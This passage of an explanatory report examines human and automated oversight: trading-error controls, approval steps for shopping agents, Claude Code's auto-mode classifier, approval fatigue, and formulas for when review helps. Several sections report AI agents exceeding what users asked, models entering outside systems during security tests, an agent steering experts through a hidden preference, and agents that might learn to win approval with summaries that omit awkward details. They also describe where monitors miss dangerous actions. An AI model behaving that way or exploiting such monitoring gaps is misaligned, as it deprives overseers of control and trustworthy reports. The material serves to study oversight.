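The teams monitoring for such errors did not catch this one in time. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While prices fell, that desk phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

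Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of such orders since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have stopped the whole order before any of it reached the market. Citigroup added it there 11 days later, and cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

### Limits before and after a trade

American brokers with direct access to exchanges must have automatic controls that block orders with the wrong price or size, duplicate orders, and orders that would put a customer or the firm over a set credit or capital limit. They must review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them. European Union rules on algorithmic trading also require firms to monitor trading live, have a kill switch that cancels all their open orders at once, and check their own records against those of exchanges and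 brokers.

| Control | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Price limit | An order far from the market price | A huge order at a normal price |
| Size limit per order | One enormous order | Thousands of small ones |
| Limit on the total position | Small orders that add up | A wrong trade within the limit |
| Check for repeated orders | A program stuck in a loop | A single mistaken order |
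| Live monitoring | Unusual patterns | Anything in an alert that nobody reads |
| Kill switch | Further orders, once someone or something triggers it | Trades already made |
| Reconciliation | Trades that no customer asked for | A trade that matches a mistaken instruction |

Knight and Citigroup show why firms need several of these controls. Knight's price limit didn't apply to the 212 orders, which could have done great damage at ordinary prices anyway. A limit on the size of single orders would not have stopped a stream of small ones, but comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the fault quickly. At Citigroup, that comparison would have shown no fault, because the algorithm was doing exactly what the trader had told it to. The order was too large, so a size limit was the right remedy.

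A limit that is set too loosely can let errors through. Citigroup's software suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. The firm had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it. The FCA concluded that the 5% setting would have suspended more of the sales.

Citigroup's new limits still allow large mistakes. If a trader who meant to sell $58 million typed $580 million, the order would be far below the $4 billion limit and probably below the limits for each stock. It would trigger a soft warning set at $100 million, but catching the error would again depend on the trader reading the warning. Lowering the hard limit to $100 million would stop this error but also block legitimate large orders, so someone would need the authority to release them.

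None of these controls checks whether the reason for a trade is sound. Suppose an AI system misreads a news report and sells $5 million of shares in a healthy company. The price and size are normal, the order appears once, and the records match. Only someone who reads the report or asks why the system is selling would notice the mistake. Lending reviewers were likewise most useful when they had information that the model did not. Trading software makes too many decisions for a person to ask about each one, so a firm may have to limit how much it can lose on plausible mistakes without expecting to catch them.

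Rules also don't ensure that the controls work. The SEC had adopted its rule in 2010, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certification five months before the failure. In its reviews, Knight had never considered that the router itself might malfunction. The firm paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC had brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

### Agents that spend money

AI agents that shop or pay for a user can make the same kinds of mistake on a smaller scale. They may buy the wrong item, order the same item twice or pay too much. Their developers generally decide which actions need the user's agreement first.

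OpenAI trained Operator, a web-browsing agent it released in January 2025, to ask before completing a purchase and to refuse banking transactions. In a test with 607 tasks involving risky actions, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. In the other 8%, the action could have gone ahead without the approval users would have expected to give. An approval step that relies on the agent to trigger it is therefore weaker than one enforced by the shop or bank.

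OpenAI also tested an earlier version without these safeguards on 100 typical tasks. It made 13 mistakes, five of them hard to reverse, such as ordering the wrong food. A hundred tasks are too few to estimate how often an agent will buy the wrong thing, and current agents are more capable. But the test still shows why confirmation before payment is useful even when most errors are trivial.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, handles purchases differently depending on whether the user is present. If the user is present, they approve the purchase by signing a record of the exact items and price before the agent pays. If the user is away, they sign instructions beforehand, such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent buys when it finds something that fits. No one reviews the particular purchase in the second case, so the protocol relies on limits, much as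 a trading firm does.

Suppose a user asks an agent for two concert tickets at no more than $100 each, and it buys two at $90 for the wrong night. The price limit wouldn't prevent this mistake. A user who saw the order first would probably notice it, unless repeated requests had led them to approve without reading, as also happens with coding tools. A spending cap set by the bank would at least prevent the agent from buying 50 tickets.

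Refunds would be an unreliable measure of such errors. Customers also return things because they change their minds, and they can't return a ticket if the seller refuses or if they notice the wrong date only after the concert. A better test would compare a random sample of purchases, including ones nobody complained about, with the users' original instructions.

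## People approving the actions of software agents

An agent that buys concert tickets may need approval once, just before it pays. A coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, can require approval hundreds of times in one session. Nearly all of its commands are harmless, but one wrong command can delete a company's database.

### Replacing the question with an automatic check

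Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve its actions. Suppose a programmer asks it to clean up old branches, which are parallel copies of a project used for trying out changes. The agent writes a command to delete them, shows it to the programmer, and waits for an answer before running it. The programmer can allow the command, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind.

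In auto mode, a language model answers most of these questions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains the steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the programmer can review later in the project's saved history.
2. A language model called the classifier checks everything else. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a wrong decision.
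3. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, including 8.5% of harmless actions. The classifier then reasons through the flagged actions more carefully, which cuts wrong blocks to 0.4%.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to turn to the user.

The classifier would block the agent from deleting branches on a shared server, because the programmer may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

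Auto mode changes the programmer's job from approving actions to monitoring them. The programmer can still interrupt the agent, but has no set time to veto each action. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. A later release extended it to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### One dangerous command per person

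Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed. The classifier judged the same commands.

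| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. At their overall catch rate, they would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. The two tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some looked less dangerous than others. Adding the classifier to human review helps far more than the reverse, since the classifier stopped 800 of the 910 commands that people approved.

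Whether six extra catches are worth the effort depends on how many prompts people must answer. If each session had 40 prompts (an invented figure), the testers answered about 7,000 prompts for each extra catch. At five seconds each, that is roughly ten hours, which would be worthwhile if it stopped a command from erasing a company's customer records. But every session in the experiment contained a dangerous command. If only one real session in 100 did, each extra catch would take about 1,000 hours. The calculation also assumes that people would check just as carefully if they knew a classifier was checking too.

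Approval has little advantage over veto in this kind of work, because a programmer who wants the task finished will respond to every prompt. In the earlier notation, *p* is close to 1 and *q* is 0.136, so about 86% of dangerous commands run under either approval or veto.

A lower threshold for blocking probably can't explain why the classifier caught more than people did. Anthropic gives no rate of wrong blocks for this experiment, but the 0.4% from March is a rough guide. For people, the 3% of all permission prompts that Claude Code users reject can stand in for the wrong override rate. With those figures, *d′* is about 3.9 for the classifier and 0.8 for people. The comparison mixes different users and software versions, but the gap is very wide.

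### Problems with the experiment

Anthropic sells the product, chose the dangerous commands and wrote the classifier's rules about what to block. A company is likely to test for the dangers it has already thought of. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the classifier's 116 misses could all come from one or two commands that it usually allows, and a different set of commands could give a very different catch rate.

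The testers had little reason to protect code that wasn't theirs, and might reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Programmers working on their own projects may be more careful. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more attentive than usual.

Because each person saw only one dangerous command, the experiment can't show whether everyone catches a few errors or a small group catches nearly all of them. If a small group does, an employer could give the review work to that group.

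People who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate didn't change. The difference between the two groups looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, much as clinicians come to dismiss medication alerts. But the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

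The classifier did somewhat worse on errors agents had made in real work. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent working for one of its employees had tried to do more than the employee wanted. The March version of the classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if they are far more careful than the average tester.

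Outside tests have found other gaps. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test in which an early version missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Much of this happened because the classifier is designed not to check edits to project files, which made up 37% of the actions that changed something, according to besthub.dev.

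*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because the user had asked for them. One published a project but overwrote part of its source code, and the other updated a database but deleted three of its tables. Neither side effect was visible in the command itself. The paper proposes running the command on an isolated copy first and giving the approver a report of what changed. With that evidence, an AI approver blocked both commands. A human approver would probably benefit too, since the typical report was less than a kilobyte.

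No outside group appears to have repeated the comparison between people and the classifier. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a response to the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't make people safe but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. Willison also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about protection against attacks.

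### Permission prompts in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are safe, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The number of people who avoid the prompts is stronger evidence. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

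*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the software had approved actions automatically, often because the user had turned off the approval prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" agrees to whatever the script contains.

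People who carefully review the code an agent writes may not review its commands as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the others was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading the code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

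Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The percentages are rough, because the developers described their own habits and don't represent the profession.

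A user who clicks "Don't ask again" out of fatigue can create a permanent rule. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They recommend that software not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, and that users be able to reject an entire approach. Otherwise, a programmer who refuses one command to delete a folder may have to refuse the agent's next three attempts to delete it another way.

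### Why people reject plans more often

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Users review a plan once, in ordinary language, while it is still easy to change course. The plan also concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent. In Wu's survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky command.

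A 39% rejection rate, like an approval rate, doesn't measure what share of errors users catch. Nobody knows how many of the rejected plans were wrong, and users may have rejected many just to add a detail.

A randomised trial gives reason to doubt that people judge an agent's plans independently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, the specialists had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The specialists didn't know this. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

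Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes its participants as professional analysts, so inexperience doesn't explain why they followed the agent. Neither option was wrong, so the trial can't show how often the analysts would have caught an error. But an agent with a hidden preference could steer a project through such choices without proposing anything a reviewer would recognise as a mistake.

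### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

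These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often each kind of session gets flagged. Suppose Anthropic's systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would then contain serious harm, and auto mode would look slightly worse. The real flagging rates could equally make auto mode look better than the published figures do. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different skills or riskier projects. For both reasons, the comparison adds little support to the experiment's result, though it is consistent with it.

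### Approval outside programming

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

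| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| An AI check passes some actions and the person decides the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The catch rates are much higher than the testers' 13.6%, but the tasks were very different. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, the prompts described them in plain language, and the study took about 11 minutes. Some of the actions were harmless enough that people may have welcomed them. Among people asked to approve each action individually, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, their catch rate would have been about 68%.

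The AI check flagged all seven unrequested actions and three that the task needed. People then approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time, so letting them make the final decision instead of the AI check cut the catch rate from 100% to 54%. The same could happen in auto mode when the agent asks the user about an action the classifier has blocked. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people noticeably more selective, though the result might differ over a working day with hundreds of prompts.

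People who wrote their own rules chose "ask" 81% of the time, which postponed the decision until the agent was working. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Their few "never" rules blocked every action they covered. Yan put the last people who joined the study in this group instead of assigning them randomly, so its results are less reliable than those of the other two groups.

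### Checking an agent's finished work

People could also let an agent finish and then check the result themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and lists each step it takes. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

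In the first, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks differed between the displays. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a reasonable process can still include an error such as a wrong price.

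The researchers then built the checklist into a new display and compared it with the original. Participants had about five minutes for each answer.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

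The counts in the first two rows are calculated from averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants stopped rejecting correct answers. The new display saved time but didn't help people catch more errors, and it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The samples are too small to rule out a modest improvement in catching errors, but a tidier record of an agent's work clearly isn't enough to make people good at checking it.

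Few people could spend four minutes on everything their agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week just to read all their agents' output.

Serious errors can therefore go unnoticed for a long time. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. One took place in January, and Anthropic noticed it about eight months later, during a second review of its records.

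### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that these failures will get worse because overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over routine work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, yet still has to step in when something unusual happens. A programmer who only approves an agent's commands may eventually be unable to tell which ones are dangerous.

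Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did with search engines, by saying that judging a search result is much easier than following a long series of actions as they happen. In response to the objection that better displays will solve the problem, they agree that displays matter but say that explanations can also create unjustified trust. The results with Magentic-UI support their view.

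The claim that people lose skill over time has less support from research on agents. The drop from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, so it isn't evidence of what happens over months. Wu and colleagues also cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users automatically approved actions and interrupted the agent more often than less experienced users did. They may have learned where their attention is most useful. Only testing the same people repeatedly over a long period could show whether their ability to spot a bad command declines.

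Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend saving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement and letting software check the rest, which is close to Anthropic's case for auto mode. But they also want employers to protect the reviewer's skills and attention, for example with breaks and regular practice without AI, and removing prompts doesn't do this.

They also warn that poor reviewing could affect the agents. If developers count approvals as good work, an agent can learn to seek approval, like the misaligned dosing system described earlier. It might, for example, write confident summaries that leave out awkward details. In Anthropic's experiment, developers using that method would have counted 910 dangerous commands as good work.

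## When the AI is right more often than its reviewer

The testers who reviewed Claude Code's commands caught so few dangerous ones that they added almost nothing to what the automatic classifier caught. Review can also do harm, because people reject some correct outputs. As an AI system improves, its reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly reject, so review that once helped can start to make results worse.

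### The break-even condition

Suppose the dosing system picks the right dose with probability *a*, and a clinician accepts or overrides each dose. The clinician overrides a share *c* of the wrong doses (the catch rate) and replaces a share *r* of those with the right dose. The clinician also overrides a share *f* of the right doses (the wrong override rate), and those patients get a wrong dose.

A patient can get the right dose in two ways. Either the AI was right and the clinician left the dose alone, or the AI was wrong and the clinician corrected it. Adding the two gives

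final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*cr*

Without review, accuracy is simply *a*. Review therefore raises accuracy only if it corrects more doses than it spoils:

(1 − *a*)*cr* > *af*

This holds as long as *a* is below *cr* / (*cr* + *f*). For a clinician who catches half the wrong doses (*c* = 0.5), replaces 80% of those correctly (*r* = 0.8) and rejects 5% of the right ones (*f* = 0.05), the break-even point is 0.4 / 0.45, or about 89%.

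| AI accuracy | Wrong doses corrected, per 1,000 | Right doses spoiled, per 1,000 | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 40 | 84.0% |
| 89% | 44 | 44.5 | 89.0% |
| 97% | 12 | 48.5 | 93.4% |
| 99% | 4 | 49.5 | 94.5% |

The clinician is equally skilled in every row. However good the AI becomes, final accuracy can't rise above 95%, because the clinician rejects 5% of right doses. The formula underestimates accuracy when several answers are acceptable, since a clinician may replace one right dose with another. For a yes-or-no question, *r* is 1, because rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one.

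Override rates alone sometimes show that review is lowering accuracy. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, showed that how often people follow an AI limits their accuracy. If the AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy on yes-or-no questions can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which answers they override. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who overrides more than twice as often as the AI errs is certain to lower accuracy. If the AI is wrong in 3% of cases, for example, a reviewer who overrides more than 6% must reject more right answers than wrong ones. A lower override rate doesn't show that review helps, because the reviewer may still be rejecting more right answers than wrong ones.

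Accuracy counts all errors equally, but they rarely do equal harm. If an uncorrected AI error costs *k* times as much as a wrong override, review pays when

*k*(1 − *a*)*cr* > *af*

With *k* = 10 and an AI that is right 97% of the time, the benefit from corrections is 10 × 0.012 = 0.12 and the harm from wrong overrides is 0.0485. Review is therefore worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy. It would be worthwhile for any *k* above about 4, and at *k* = 10 it would remain so until the AI was right 98.8% of the time.

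The reviewer's skill matters as much as the weights. Clinicians A and B from the section on measurement each saw 80 wrong doses and 9,800 right ones. If each correctly replaces 80% of the wrong doses they catch, A corrects 16 wrong doses and spoils 98 right ones, so an uncorrected error must be at least six times as harmful as a wrong override to justify A's review. B corrects 48 and spoils 58, so B's review is justified if an uncorrected error is about 1.2 times as harmful.

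### People with AI compared with AI alone

To find out which side of the break-even point real reviewers are on, researchers have to test the reviewers alone, the AI alone and the two together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are mostly evidence about AI that advises. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

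| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but where the AI was more accurate than people alone, people usually made its results worse. One of the studies kept the AI's accuracy at 73% and the screen the same while changing the task. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and reached 69% with the AI, so their overrides lowered accuracy by four points compared with the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and reached 90% with the AI, 17 points more than the AI alone. Since the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, the difference must come from how well people chose what to override. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that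 people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

Most of these experiments used older AI, but a much larger update suggests that the problem persists with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the overall loss in the earlier analysis disappeared when it covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that the problem was fading.

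The second figure uses the 171 results, from 54 experiments, that include a test of the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20 but is still significant. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results also vary too much between experiments for the average to predict the outcome in any one workplace. Still, an almost entirely different set of studies produced the same pattern as before.

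### Doctors who leave out good suggestions

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 101 American physicians on written cases based on real requests for a specialist's opinion. Each physician wrote a plan for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with the language model GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had already rated how much good or harm each possible action would do, and a program scored the plans against those ratings.

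Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians who used it still scored below leading models working alone. The chat records show that GPT-5.4 had suggested many appropriate actions that the physicians left out. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model. The physicians therefore knew things the model had missed, but they lost much of the benefit by discarding good advice, which means that their *f* in the formula was too high.

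Part of the gap may come from how physicians write. The program often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it, and many of the missing items were about counselling and follow-up, which a physician may take for granted. But the instructions did ask for complete plans.

Other trials had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials of physicians using language models, and physicians with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in any of them. However, the evidence is limited. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled only two studies on diagnostic accuracy, and the confidence interval for AI's effect on clinicians' accuracy ran from 0.08 times to 33 times.

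The formula also applies when the AI checks the person. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions and could change their answers after seeing an AI's answer and sources. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and abandoned 23 of their 521 right ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. If the physicians take the AI's place in the formula, *a* is 0.71, *cr* is 0.51 and *f* is 0.044. The break-even point is about 92%, so a second opinion would have helped even much better physicians.

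### Rejecting good advice

People sometimes reject advice they know to be better than their own judgement. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) paid 220 people to sort 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle. After each answer they saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time, and they earned $5 if their final answer in a randomly chosen round was correct. Everyone had a short video call with Almog at the end, and half knew beforehand that the call would cover how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

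People's first answers were right 47% of the time. With the AI's help, those who expected no review reached 80.9%, four points less than if they had always switched. Those who expected a review reached only 78.2%. They switched to the AI's answer in 4.5 percentage points fewer rounds, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. Almog estimates the accuracy *x* of the answers they kept in those extra rounds from

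4.5 × 0.85 − 2.7 = 4.5*x*

This gives *x* = 0.25, so in the extra rejections that the prospect of a review caused, people replaced advice that was 85% accurate with answers that were right about 25% of the time. The 25% is a rough figure because both differences have wide margins of error.

The estimate may even overstate how well the participants did. The AI's 85% accuracy covers all the pictures, including those on which the person and the AI already agreed. They disagreed in 55% of rounds, and if nearly all their shared answers were right, the AI was right in only about 73% of the disagreements. Using 73% in the equation lowers *x* to 13%.

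More people felt uncomfortable about the call when they expected a review (42, compared with 27 in the other group), although Almog's opinion of them could not affect their pay. An employer who tracks how often reviewers follow the AI, hoping to make them more careful, could therefore raise *f* without catching more errors.

The content of the advice matters too. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true, and showed them the verdicts of an invented AI system. People followed a system with 89% accuracy more than one with 54%, but their changes to its verdicts either worsened the results or made no difference. They departed further from a verdict when the system was more confident, especially when it judged an account to be a lie. Loconte and colleagues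 suggest that people overrate their ability to spot lies and dislike accusing anyone. Reviewers of fraud alerts may be similarly reluctant to accuse people.

### What average accuracy leaves out

A reviewer who is worse than the AI on average may still be better on particular cases, even though these results suggest removing the reviewer once the AI is clearly better. Suppliers improved on a credit model's advice about obscure customers they had dealt with for years, and child-welfare workers could hear the calls that their tool had scored wrongly. Such information can raise *c* and lower *f* together because it gives the reviewer a specific reason to object.

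People and AI tend to make different mistakes, even when the person has no information that the AI lacks. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone. The study shows that human judgement can improve accuracy even when the AI is better. But the researchers combined separate diagnoses rather than asking people to approve the AI's, so the study does not show that a reviewer with the final say would improve accuracy too.

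Rare but severe errors can also justify review. Suppose one in 1,000 of a coding agent's commands is dangerous (an invented figure). Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and the 3% of prompts that users reject can again stand in for *f*. Reviewers would then stop about 0.14 dangerous commands and 30 harmless ones in every 1,000. Review would be worthwhile if a dangerous command did at least 220 times as much harm as a needless rejection. That is easy to believe when a rejection wastes a minute and the command could delete a company's records. This calculation compares review with no check, not with an automatic classifier.

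Wrongly overriding an AI can sometimes cause serious harm. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of Wu and colleagues' cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems' recommendations. A physician who rejects a good recommendation may therefore do as much harm as one who accepts a bad one. More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, and a reviewer who examines only the proposed actions will probably miss them.

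Misalignment is harder still to judge from averages. A system could be right in nearly every ordinary case and harmful in a few that matter enormously. To allow for this, let each type of error *i* make up a share *eᵢ* of all outputs and have its own cost *kᵢ*, catch rate *cᵢ* and replacement rate *rᵢ*. Review pays if

Σ *eᵢkᵢcᵢrᵢ* > *af*

Suppose the clinician from the table reviews an AI that is right 97% of the time, and an ordinary mistake does as much harm as a wrong override. If that harm counts as 1, correcting ordinary mistakes prevents an average of 0.012 per output, while wrong overrides add 0.0485. Now suppose that one output in 10,000 is deliberately harmful and does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, and that stopping it is enough to prevent the harm. If the clinician stops 10% of these outputs, review prevents another 0.1, so its benefit easily outweighs the harm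 from wrong overrides. If the clinician stops only 1%, review prevents another 0.01, for a total of 0.022, which is less than the harm from wrong overrides.

The AI's high average accuracy is a bad argument for removing the reviewer, because the AI's own accuracy is the same with or without one. The possibility that the AI is misaligned is an equally weak argument for keeping a reviewer who has almost no chance of noticing it. Only a test that includes misaligned outputs can measure how likely the reviewer is to notice them.

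### Sending only selected cases to a person

If people add value only in some cases, an obvious solution is to send them only those. Suppose the AI refers a share *s* of cases to a person. If the person is right in a share *h* of the referred cases and the AI would have been right in a share *b*, overall accuracy changes by

*s*(*h* − *b*)

Whether a reviewer helps depends on how their accuracy compares with the AI's on the cases referred to them, not on their average accuracy. A reviewer who is less accurate overall still helps if the referral rule selects cases where the reviewer is more accurate, and does harm if it selects cases that are harder for people than for the AI.

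*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI, people and a combination of the two on 1,586 questions about general knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small and now dated model, and more than 420 people answered the questions independently. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. When the AI kept the questions it was confident about and passed others to people, accuracy rose only to 69.3%.

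People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect referral rule would have reached about 78% accuracy. The actual rule achieved almost none of this gain because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions where the AI was least confident, it scored 37.7% and people working alone scored 28.4%. These were mostly questions that were hard for everyone. Similarly, the risky loans that an algorithm assesses poorly can be the ones underwriters judge least accurately.

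On those difficult questions, the researchers also showed people the AI's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. This raised people's accuracy to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's, mostly because they got better at accepting good suggestions rather than at catching bad ones. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestion was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

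People weren't clearly better than the AI at detecting deception either, though this is where one might most want a human reviewer. On one of the three deception tests, people scored 83% and the AI 82%, but the AI led 82% to 73% and 58% to 42% on the other two. The participants were members of the public, so specialists might do better.

General rules for combining two opinions also have a theoretical limit. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers yes-or-no questions on which each party gives a probability that is correct on average. It proves that any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a decision will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same one. It is safe to let one party decide only the obvious cases, but even a very high probability doesn't make a case obvious. The theorem doesn't rule out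 gains in a particular job, but they require some knowledge of how the two parties' information differs.

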